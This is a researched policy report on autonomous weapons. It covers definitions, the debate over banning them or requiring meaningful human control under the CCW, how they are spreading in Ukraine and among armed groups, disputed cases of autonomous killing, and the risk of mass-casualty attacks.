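# An International Ban and Meaningful Human Control as Ways to Limit the Spread of Autonomous Weapons

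## What are autonomous weapons, and what are the two proposed remedies?

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and landmines work on the same principle without a computer. Newer models fly, search wide areas and use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, and the means to build them are spreading among states and armed groups. The two main remedies in the international debate are a treaty that bans some or all autonomous weapons and a rule that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force.

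### Identify, select, engage

Autonomous weapons are defined by what they do, whatever technology they contain. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how they work. It was published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight or some other signal. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, which is a general pattern such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. Either AI or a simple device such as a pressure plate can do the matching. Most of the legal argument starts from the fact that whoever activates such a weapon does not choose, and probably does not know, which object or person it will hit, or exactly when and where.

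The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs the American military's use of these weapons, has nearly the same definition, but it names only two functions, select and engage, and treats selection as identifying a target for engagement. Drafts at the United Nations, where the weapons are usually called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), list "identify" as a third function. So does the characterisation that states adopted by consensus in September 2026, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines. The third function can matter because some delegations argued that a system must perform every listed function autonomously to count as an autonomous weapon, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a record of the UN talks. On that reading, a state could keep a weapon outside the rules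 by leaving one function to a person.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition, even if it has an advanced autopilot, because an operator decides what it attacks. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can navigate by itself.

Decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions to a person who makes the decision, also fall outside the definition. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, separate three stages of a military operation: deciding to start it, choosing targets during it, and using a particular weapon against a particular target. Decision-support software works at the middle stage, and the people who accept its proposals may pass them to operators of any weapon, autonomous or not. The distinction is sound for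 sorting equipment, but it doesn't ensure that people exercise judgement, since a person can approve a computer's list of targets without checking it.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify weapons by the role a person plays in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation.

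These labels are useful but misleading. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive, would drop them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he points out that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, although senior officials sometimes talk as if it did. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which commanders can exercise before launch. He objects that "in the loop" suggests continuous supervision, which many ordinary weapons never had; nobody can steer an unguided shell after firing it, for example. The phrase also obscures differences between levels of command, because a general who approves a mission and an operator who approves a single shot are both "in the loop", though they know very different things about what is about to happen.

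This argument can hide a difference in what the pilot chooses, as Horowitz's own example shows. He imagines an air-to-air missile that flies beyond radio contact, switches on its seeker, looks for a target with a computer-vision algorithm and destroys it. The missile cannot be recalled. He compares it with today's radar-guided missiles and finds that the difference is a smarter seeker. But a pilot who fires at a particular aircraft has chosen that aircraft, while a pilot who releases a missile to find one has chosen only a kind of target and an area of sky. The ICRC's concern is about this difference.

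Another weakness of the labels is that they record whether a person is present but not what that person understands. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes made this point to UN delegates early in the debate. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. The labels would still classify that person as in the loop.

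### Five weapons compared

Horowitz and Kahn prefer to treat autonomy as a spectrum. Five cases show why, and also show where the functional definition still separates autonomous weapons from others.

A landmine that explodes when someone steps on it is autonomous. Its plate senses weight, which is its target profile, and nobody intervenes after the mine is laid. The ICRC calls such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. A mine that a soldier sets off by command is not an autonomous weapon. The American directive does not cover mines.

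The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that has defended American warships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, Horowitz explains, the operator turns on an automatic mode in which the gun engages them faster than a human could. In that mode the Phalanx is a supervised autonomous weapon, working close to the ship against objects that are plainly attacking it.

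The next case is a piloted drone with terminal guidance. The pilot flies it to the area and marks a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the last stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Neither the ICRC nor the U.S. Department of Defense counts this as autonomous, because a person picked the target. The department calls it semi-autonomous. But if the software loses the vehicle and homes in on a similar one nearby, it has in effect chosen the target. For homing munitions that lock on after launch, the directive relies on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets lie within the seeker's view. That probability depends on how crowded the area is.

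A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles before it strikes. One that waits for any enemy radar to start transmitting is autonomous, because the user chooses only the type of target and the weapon selects the particular radar to hit. Under the directive, a weapon can still count as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not if the operator selects only a general class, such as one model of tank.

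The last example is a drone that searches for people. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes an early case, probably the first to kill, in which ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years ago and killed at least two soldiers. The article quotes the maker as saying that after launch "everything will be dead" in the selected area. Like the landmine, this drone is an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, which means that people are its direct targets, but the drone can also go and look for them.

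The definition counts four of the five weapons as autonomous (the Phalanx only in automatic mode), although few people would want to treat them alike. They differ in their kind of target, the size of the area they cover, how long they stay active and whether anyone can call them off. Proposals for regulation rely heavily on these differences.

### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, covers every weapon, including those invented after states wrote the rules. Three principles govern attacks.

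*Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians, as well as fighters who have surrendered or are defenceless because of their wounds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one about to shoot.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a radar beside an empty road may be lawful, but the same strike may be unlawful an hour later if refugees have filled the road.

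The rule of *precautions in attack* requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, reduce harm to civilians and call off the strike if the facts change. The ICRC argues that this rule may require commanders to choose a weapon that an operator can stop in time, when feasible, over an autonomous one that acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

States must also review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Under the ICRC's reading, a drone needs a new review if its machine-learning software changes how it selects targets.

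Autonomy makes these rules harder to follow because the user must make the judgement earlier. Nobody assesses each strike once the weapon is active, so before switching it on, the user has to assess every strike that might happen across the whole area and period. This is manageable for ten minutes over open sea but may be impossible for a day over a town. The difficulty also depends on the target. A warship or a tank is a military objective by nature and will still be one in an hour, but a utility truck is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and a similar truck may be carrying a fleeing family. The ICRC concludes that users can comply only under strict limits on targets, duration and place. It also acknowledges that states disagree about which of those limits existing law already imposes, which is one of its reasons for wanting a treaty.

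### The CCW and decision by consensus

Governments have mainly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or indiscriminate harm. The treaty has 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Its detailed rules are in protocols that each cover a type of weapon, such as one that restricts incendiary weapons and another that bans lasers designed to blind. A new protocol is therefore the obvious form for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

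The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject and held three informal expert meetings. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which, despite its name, is open to all parties, other states, international organisations and campaign groups. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces its sessions. Since 2024 the Group has worked on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result will be binding. Its chair circulates successive drafts, which diplomats call the rolling text.

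Under its mandate, reproduced in GGE on LAWS (2022), the Group must "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". This means that a text passes only if no participating state objects, so a single government can block what nearly all the others want. At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the conference settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status.

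### Proliferation and the two remedies

Proliferation, the spread of a weapon, can be horizontal or vertical. Horizontal proliferation is the spread to new holders, as when a state buys its first autonomous drones or an armed group assembles some from commercial parts. Vertical proliferation is an increase in the number or capability of the weapons that existing holders have. A measure can slow one without affecting the other. For example, export controls may keep a weapon from new holders while existing holders build thousands more.

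Much of the debate about remedies grew out of concern about whether armed forces can use these weapons lawfully and humanely, not about their spread. The ICRC's 2026 paper expressly excludes proliferation risks from its scope. A remedy that made the use of these weapons more lawful would not necessarily limit their spread.

In its simplest form, a ban is a promise by states not to develop, produce, possess, transfer or use the weapons it covers. Few detailed proposals cover everything that meets the functional definition, because that would include ships' missile defences. The ICRC supports what diplomats call a two-tier approach. A treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and would restrict the rest.

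In its simplest form, the control rule forbids using a weapon to apply force unless people understand, decide on and can limit that use of force well enough to be responsible for it. Campaigners and many scholars call this "meaningful human control", while the 2025 UN drafts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Horowitz reports that the United States has consistently opposed the term "meaningful human control", arguing that it implies more human supervision than many existing guided weapons have.

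The two remedies overlap because a rule requiring human control can amount to a ban on some weapons. If a binding rule allows a weapon to be used only when its user can anticipate and limit the effects, it bans all use of a drone swarm whose collective behaviour nobody can predict, even if its text doesn't mention swarms. A radar-hunting munition might meet the same test over the sea but not over a city, so the rule would allow only the use at sea. Stop Killer Robots uses this reasoning when it argues that many complex systems could never be under meaningful human control.

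The UN drafts show that a ban and a human control requirement overlap. According to Digital Watch's summary, a November 2024 version included a prohibition on employing LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, which states a control requirement as a ban. The same idea appears twice in the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). One paragraph prohibits using LAWS if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. A later paragraph lists measures by which states should maintain human judgement and control, including ensuring that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.

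The two remedies overlap only partly. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would forbid such a weapon even if its commander understood it perfectly and could switch it off at any moment. A control rule applies when someone uses a weapon, and by itself it does not stop a factory from making the weapon or a government from selling it. The December 2025 draft narrows this gap, which directly affects proliferation, with a separate paragraph under which states are to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, with an exception for training and countermeasures.

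All of this also depends on the control rule being binding. The same draft calls human judgement and control "needed" and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it, which is weaker language than its outright prohibitions. When the Group finished its report in 2026, Turkey's delegate stated for the record, according to the United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. If that reading prevails, the control wording will not prohibit anything that was previously lawful.

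## How do autonomous weapons spread, and how far have they spread?

Autonomous weapons spread easily because almost all their components also have civilian uses. A drone that finds its own target needs a camera, a small computer and software that recognises objects, and anyone can buy or download all three. Armies at war have a reason to combine them. Armed drones in general have now reached hundreds of armed groups. Drones that select their own targets are harder to count because they can look just like piloted ones from the outside. The public evidence for them comes from a handful of attacks, mostly in Ukraine.

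### From civilian parts to onboard targeting

Autonomous weapons can be built largely from ordinary commercial parts. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, analysed 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and other uncrewed systems. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, which supplied 69 percent of the memory, 57 percent of the processors and 38 percent of the sensors. Most were commercial-grade parts, and they reached Russia despite sanctions. One of them, a minicomputer from the American company Nvidia, costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told the New York Times that it sells the product to students, developers and start-ups, though not in Russia, and that resellers offer it widely (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It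 was guided entirely by AI*).

Software also moves from civilian products into weapons. The Russian company ZALA Aero makes the Lancet, a loitering munition, as well as civilian drones that inspect energy infrastructure and spot fires using image-analysis software called IRRA. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that he can switch on an AI feature he called "Ira" in the last phase of an attack, and Bondar infers that the weapon uses the same software. The similar name is weak evidence, but the inference is consistent with another of her cases, the V2U, a newer Russian attack drone that reportedly recognises objects with a widely available image-recognition model.

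Once such software works, copying it costs almost nothing, while manufacturers still have to build each additional airframe and warhead. However, recognition software finds only the kinds of object in its training images, so a new user who wants to attack different objects, or the same ones in different terrain, needs new data.

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let drones do their own targeting. A pilot usually steers an attack drone over a radio link while watching its camera feed. If a jammer blocks the link, the pilot loses control of the drone, often just short of the target. A drone with onboard targeting can finish the attack without the link. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) lists overcoming jamming and relying less on human operators among the benefits that Russia and Ukraine seek from AI drones.

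Armies have begun with terminal guidance, which leaves the choice of target to a person. The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, carries a simple tracker that follows the chosen object by contrast and movement, without classifying it as a tank or a van. This works only if the link survives until the pilot has found a target. If jamming cuts the link sooner, the software has to find the target too. The V2U drone shifted to this use of software within months. Those that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no communication equipment.

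Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control without a radio link that could be jammed. But the cable's weight shortens the flight and reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry. These drones also still need pilots, and Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets themselves.

War also provides footage of real targets and quickly shows what works. Volunteers in garage workshops designed the Molniya drone, which was first reported in combat in May 2024. The Russian government then paid for mass production. Skills have spread along with the drones. Project Archangel, a volunteer network that began in 2022, has opened training centres in about 20 Russian cities and taught thousands of people to fly. Ukraine has also collected extensive battlefield data, and Britain's Ministry of Defence helps to fund the Ukrainian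 military's new AI centre, as the news agency AP (2026) reported.

Companies without this contact with the front have done worse. By August 2025, industry observers expected Kronshtadt, which depends on Russian state contracts, to go bankrupt. The company has advertised drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that any had reached the battlefield, so manufacturers' announcements are a poor guide to how far these weapons have spread.

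Exports spread finished designs to new holders, who may then learn to make the weapons themselves. Early in the Ukraine war, Russia couldn't make one-way attack drones in large numbers, so it turned to Iran for technology and then developed its own capacity (McAuliffe, 2026, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*). An enemy can also learn from weapons it captures. Some of the Russian drones that reached the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026 failed to explode, and Ukrainian officials say investigators could examine the software because it wasn't encrypted.

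Armed groups rely more on imitation and on help from one another. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how groups in Myanmar adopted drones quickly by using commercial parts, sharing openly available knowledge through informal networks and improvising production. Finabel (2026), a body through which European armies cooperate, traces drone expertise from armed groups in the Middle East to jihadist groups in the Sahel. In Somalia, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State are working with Yemen's Houthi rebels to develop drones, according to ADF Magazine. These accounts concern drones in general, but the same contacts could pass on targeting software.

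### Why nuclear weapons spread more slowly

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial plants that are hard to hide, and nobody can buy weapons quantities of either on an open market. The basic physics has been public for decades, so the main obstacle is getting the material, which inspectors can monitor. More than eighty years after the first nuclear explosion, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States hold over 90 percent of the estimated 12,241 weapons, according to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025).

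No part of a small autonomous drone is scarce in this way. Advanced processors come closest, because few companies design them, but the ones in the Russian drones are consumer products. The contrast is weaker for large weapons, because a warship or jet that selects its own targets still requires a shipyard or an aircraft industry, and only its software is easy to copy.

### What would confirm an autonomous attack

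Autonomous weapons, by the functional definition, have existed for decades. Israel developed the Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, in the 1980s. It is unclear whether AI has selected people as targets and killed them.

Recent accounts disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons exist yet. In August 2026, the Norwegian news agency NTB reported that nobody had confirmed the existence of weapons that select targets on the battlefield and attack people without human involvement, but that partly autonomous weapons had been used in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran (*FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*, Digi.no, 2026). Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* bases the conclusion in its title on more than a dozen interviews. Other accounts treat the first autonomous killings as established fact.

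Some of the disagreement arises because writers apply different standards. Euromaidan Press counts only weapons that navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot, "all in one package". McAuliffe's statement that the scenario "has not yet arrived" refers to a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones, so it could be true even if a few such drones have flown.

To confirm an autonomous killing, investigators would need to show that no operator was directing the drone during the attack and that its software chose the target, because a drone can also follow an object that a person has marked or fly to preset coordinates. They would also need to show that this drone, and not another weapon nearby, killed the victims. To call it an autonomous attack on people, they would need proof that the software was set to search for people. Since both sides in a war have reasons to exaggerate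 or deny such attacks, someone independent should be able to check the evidence, ideally using the drone's own software and flight records.

Video alone can mislead viewers about whether AI guided a strike. ZALA Aero reported that a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, which might suggest that AI controlled the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar's organisation that the flight path looked more like a person steering.

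### Libya, 2020

The earliest well-known claim concerns the Libyan civil war. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government, using Turkish equipment, drove back troops loyal to commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision.

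Headlines about killer robots followed, as did a dispute, which Rešlová documents in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the ICRC's online casebook. According to a Utrecht University commentary, those few lines are the report's only reference to autonomous use. The panel named piloted drones and autonomous weapons together without saying which had hit what. It didn't say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also points out. The Verge, a technology news site, applied the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces, but in the panel's paragraph the phrase appears to describe air-defence systems.

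Two specialists read the passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought that it "heavily implies" the use of machine learning to find targets. The manufacturer advertises the Kargu-2's algorithms as effective against vehicles and people. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could work autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was." He noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in that battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

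McDonald's reading is safer, partly because a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in autonomous use as in manual use. Kallenborn himself made this point, explaining that autonomy is a matter of programming. The case is good evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode reached a civil war through a foreign supplier, but weak evidence that anyone switched that mode on.

### Bakhmut, 2024

The drone attack near Bakhmut would be a much clearer case if it happened as its source, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, describes. He told New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that in 2024 his company's quadcopters flew to the front line in what he called "Terminator Mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all", not even video. By his account, nobody could have chosen a particular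 soldier or called off the attack.

The missing video is also the main weakness of the evidence, because nobody watched the strikes. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones inspected the area later and found two dead soldiers. Other weapons also kill people on the front line, so a later inspection cannot easily show which weapon killed whom.

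Kokhanovskyy also stands to gain from the story. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine currently prohibits fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and that he wants the government to change this rule. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which for now need a person only at the last step. Castellanos-Jankiewicz presents the deaths as fact, but Small Wars Journal introduces Kokhanovskyy's claim with "if true" and calls the mission a one-off test. That caution is justified until the drones' records or the unit that launched them back up the maker's account.

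### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The best physical evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a Molniya drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall and exploded on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian military officials and drone experts told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once close, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks.

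Investigators based this on several findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. The wreckage contained Nvidia minicomputers, whose memory held terrain images for navigation and, officials said, code showing which types of object the drones had been trained to recognise and attack. New York Times journalists photographed the minicomputers in two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model.

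These findings support different parts of the claim. The missing antennas and the radio silence suggest that nobody was steering, but a drone flying to preset coordinates would be silent too. The minicomputer indicates that the drone could have recognised objects. Only the code shows that it was supposed to choose among them, and the public has only the Ukrainian side's description of it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, notes that the original article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module is the best evidence she knows of for Russian experiments with self-targeting drones, and that the three deaths would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

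Operators chose the station, the software was meant to pick out an object there, and the drone hit a wall. So even if every Ukrainian finding is correct, the machine did not select people to attack. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, cites the newspaper's report for the claim that Russian drones are "deciding which humans to kill", but the claim goes well beyond the report. The difference between selecting an object and selecting people may also explain why NTB described the Zaporizhzhia findings but still called autonomous attacks on people unconfirmed.

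Whether the drone was autonomous depends partly on what counts as its target. People chose the station before launch, but the software chose which propane tank to hit there. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as those whose user doesn't choose the specific object they strike, which favours counting the tank as the target and the drone as autonomous.

The V2U may have come closer to selecting people. Bondar judges that Russia has "likely" used it as a fully autonomous weapon. She writes that in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly detected vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and then attacked. But V2Us from the following two months had modems, so an operator could have been in contact during that attack. TechRadar reported that Ukrainian intelligence classifies the V2U as AI-enabled, but that other sources have not independently confirmed this.

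Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza knew of no deaths from attacks in these tests.

### Producers, prices and armed groups

Countries are making armed drones of all kinds in very large numbers. In April 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Ukraine's arms sector includes more than 2,000 manufacturers and military technology companies, AP reports. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that countries are producing and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before. SIPRI also sees states shifting towards more autonomous drones that use AI.

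Low prices help explain the growth. Bondar puts the original Molniya at about $300 and a version with better optics and a satellite link at about $5,000, while common estimates for a Lancet are around $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engine Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets. Every Molniya now in mass production has basic AI functions, including terminal guidance. Molniyas entered combat with limited autonomy in 2024, and the drones in Zaporizhzhia, which belonged to the same family, may have been choosing their own targets two years later.

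Armed groups have adopted drones quickly. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, counted 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks in the previous five years. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 58 of them did so for the first time in 2025, and that groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year. A study reported by IT Brief UK counted 565 groups, including criminal cartels, over the longer period from 2018 to 2025, and found that recorded drone attacks rose by more than 11,500 percent in that time.

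Counts of drone attacks vary widely by source, but those for Colombia and Africa have all risen steeply. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded none, 61 and 333 in the same years, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). In Africa, analysts counted nearly 60 attacks by insurgent drones in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. Two groups in Mali carried out more than half of the 2025 attacks.

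None of these figures separates autonomous drones from piloted ones. ACLED attributes part of the growth to groups that turn commercial drones into weapons, and these drones normally have pilots. Far fewer actors are publicly known to have AI that selects targets. Turkey makes a quadcopter with an autonomous mode, Russia has probably used such drones in combat, and Ukraine has tested them. More may follow soon, though not necessarily for use against people. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko says Ukraine has "partly implemented" automation for interceptors that would hunt Russian attack drones, and entrepreneur Yaroslav Azhnyuk claims that thousands could be in place by the end of 2026.

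## What dangers would their spread create?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a treaty, thinks that much of the debate about autonomous weapons rests on a "sole ownership fallacy", which he described to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) as the assumption that only one's own armed forces, and perhaps those of allies, will have the weapons. Autonomous weapons keep soldiers out of harm's way only until opponents have them too, when the same soldiers become targets. Most of the dangers that critics describe grow as the weapons spread, but one, easier wars of aggression, is probably worst while few have them.

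### Killing at scale

In July 2015, AI researchers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The letter now has 34,378 signatures, and Russell (2022) counts 4,667 AI researchers among the signatories. They predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce, and would then reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords.

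Russell worries most about scalability, which rifles lack. A weapon is scalable, as Russell argued in *Robots in war* (2016), if its owner can do more damage just by having more of it. A million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers to carry them, and supporting that many soldiers takes something like a nation-state, whereas a few people could buy and program a million autonomous weapons. Russell told the Lords that a small group could launch as many as it could afford, conceivably millions, with the lethal effect of a hydrogen bomb. The software could pick out victims by age, sex or ethnicity. The death toll could also climb gradually from ten to a hundred thousand, without any single event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion to make other states step in.

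Russell and a group of film-makers made this argument in a 2017 short film, *Slaughterbots*. In it, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter that kills selected people, and unknown attackers then strike the US Congress and university students in several countries. Russell told Crowder (2017) that he wanted to show that autonomous weapons turn into weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". When the film premiered at the CCW meeting that November, the Russian ambassador told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Onboard targeting arrived sooner than the ambassador predicted, but mass attacks like those in the film have not happened.

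Autonomy would let far fewer people carry out a large attack. Suppose an attacker wants to send 1,000 small drones against 1,000 targets at the same moment. If the drones are piloted, each needs its own pilot for the whole flight, so the attack takes 1,000 pilots plus a crew to prepare and launch the drones. If preparing one drone takes six minutes, a crew of ten can prepare all 1,000 in ten hours. An attack with autonomous drones would need only that crew, roughly a hundredth of the staff.

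Autonomy replaces fewer pilots if the attacker doesn't need to launch every drone at once. If each pilot flies ten drones a day, one after another, 100 pilots could launch all 1,000 within a day. Autonomy replaces the most pilots in a simultaneous attack, which is also the kind most likely to overwhelm defences.

Some drones will fail, and defenders will stop others. Russell thinks a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is adequate by military standards. The table combines his figure with two assumed levels of defence.

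| Assumption | Hits from 1,000 drones | Drones needed for 1,000 hits | Pilots needed if all fly at once | Days for ten people to prepare them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every drone works, no defences | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 80% work, no defences | 800 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1.25 |
| 80% work, defences stop half of those | 400 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| 80% work, defences stop nine in ten of those | 80 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12.5 |

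Good defences make the attack expensive. At $600 per drone, roughly the price of the simplest Molniya plus a small computer, the cost rises from $600,000 in the first row to $7.5 million in the last. Ten people could still prepare the larger attack in under two weeks, but they would be limited by money, explosives, transport and the difficulty of keeping 12,500 drones secret.

The table overstates the attacker's chance of success by treating failures as independent. Russell suggests sending three weapons instead of one, and if failures are independent, at least one of the three will work 99.2 percent of the time. But all the drones run the same software, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. Russell told the Lords that researchers had used nearly invisible markings to make an image-recognition program mistake a plastic turtle for a rifle. If defenders found markings that hid their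 vehicles or uniforms in the same way, sending more drones would not help.

Requiring a person to approve each attack doesn't necessarily restore the old limit on the number of attacks. If the drones fly themselves and a person spends 15 seconds approving each target, 17 people can approve 1,000 attacks in 15 minutes.

Simple arithmetic shows that an attack with autonomous weapons would need fewer people, but the claim that they could become weapons of mass destruction assumes an arsenal that nobody is known to have built. Russell calls his example of a million tiny drones in one shipping container speculative. The closest demonstrations show only coordinated flight. Altmann and Sauer (2017) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, for example, that the Pentagon flew a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones in 2016. They add that very small drones have little power on board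 and carry a few hundred grams at most. This limit protects buildings more than people, since Russell estimates that three grams of explosive could kill someone at close range. A stronger objection to the claim is that making hundreds of thousands of weapons takes a factory, which is much harder to hide than a launch crew.

### Terrorists, criminals and repressive governments

Armed groups are often short of the trained people that autonomy replaces. They can also accept a cruder weapon. The physicist Altmann and the political scientist Sauer point out that a professional army wants autonomous weapons that are reliable and comply with international humanitarian law, while a group that doesn't care whom it kills can skip most of the work needed to achieve this. In 2017 they already thought a remotely controlled armed drone could feasibly be converted to fire whenever a simple program recognised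 a pattern. They expected terrorists to use such weapons indiscriminately and, where possible, for assassinations. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a similar warning, based on experience with other weapons, which both states and armed groups have acquired, modified and misused.

Hundreds of armed groups already attack with piloted drones, which shows that the demand exists. Their attacks also support the best counterargument, that crude weapons already do what most terrorists want. Russell largely accepts this. He told the Lords that Islamic State had successfully converted civilian drones, and that autonomy would have given it "no particular advantage" at that scale because human pilots were available and more effective.

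His concession needs some qualification after the fighting in Ukraine. Jamming makes onboard targeting useful even for a single drone, and a drone without a radio link gives police no signal to trace back to the attacker. Still, a group with five drones can usually find five pilots. Autonomy would help it far more if it had thousands of weapons, and it probably can't make that many itself. The danger from terrorists therefore depends heavily on whether states mass-produce small anti-personnel weapons that then end up outside government control. Russell compares this to the spread of the AK-47, and estimates that around 100 million of those rifles are in non-government hands.

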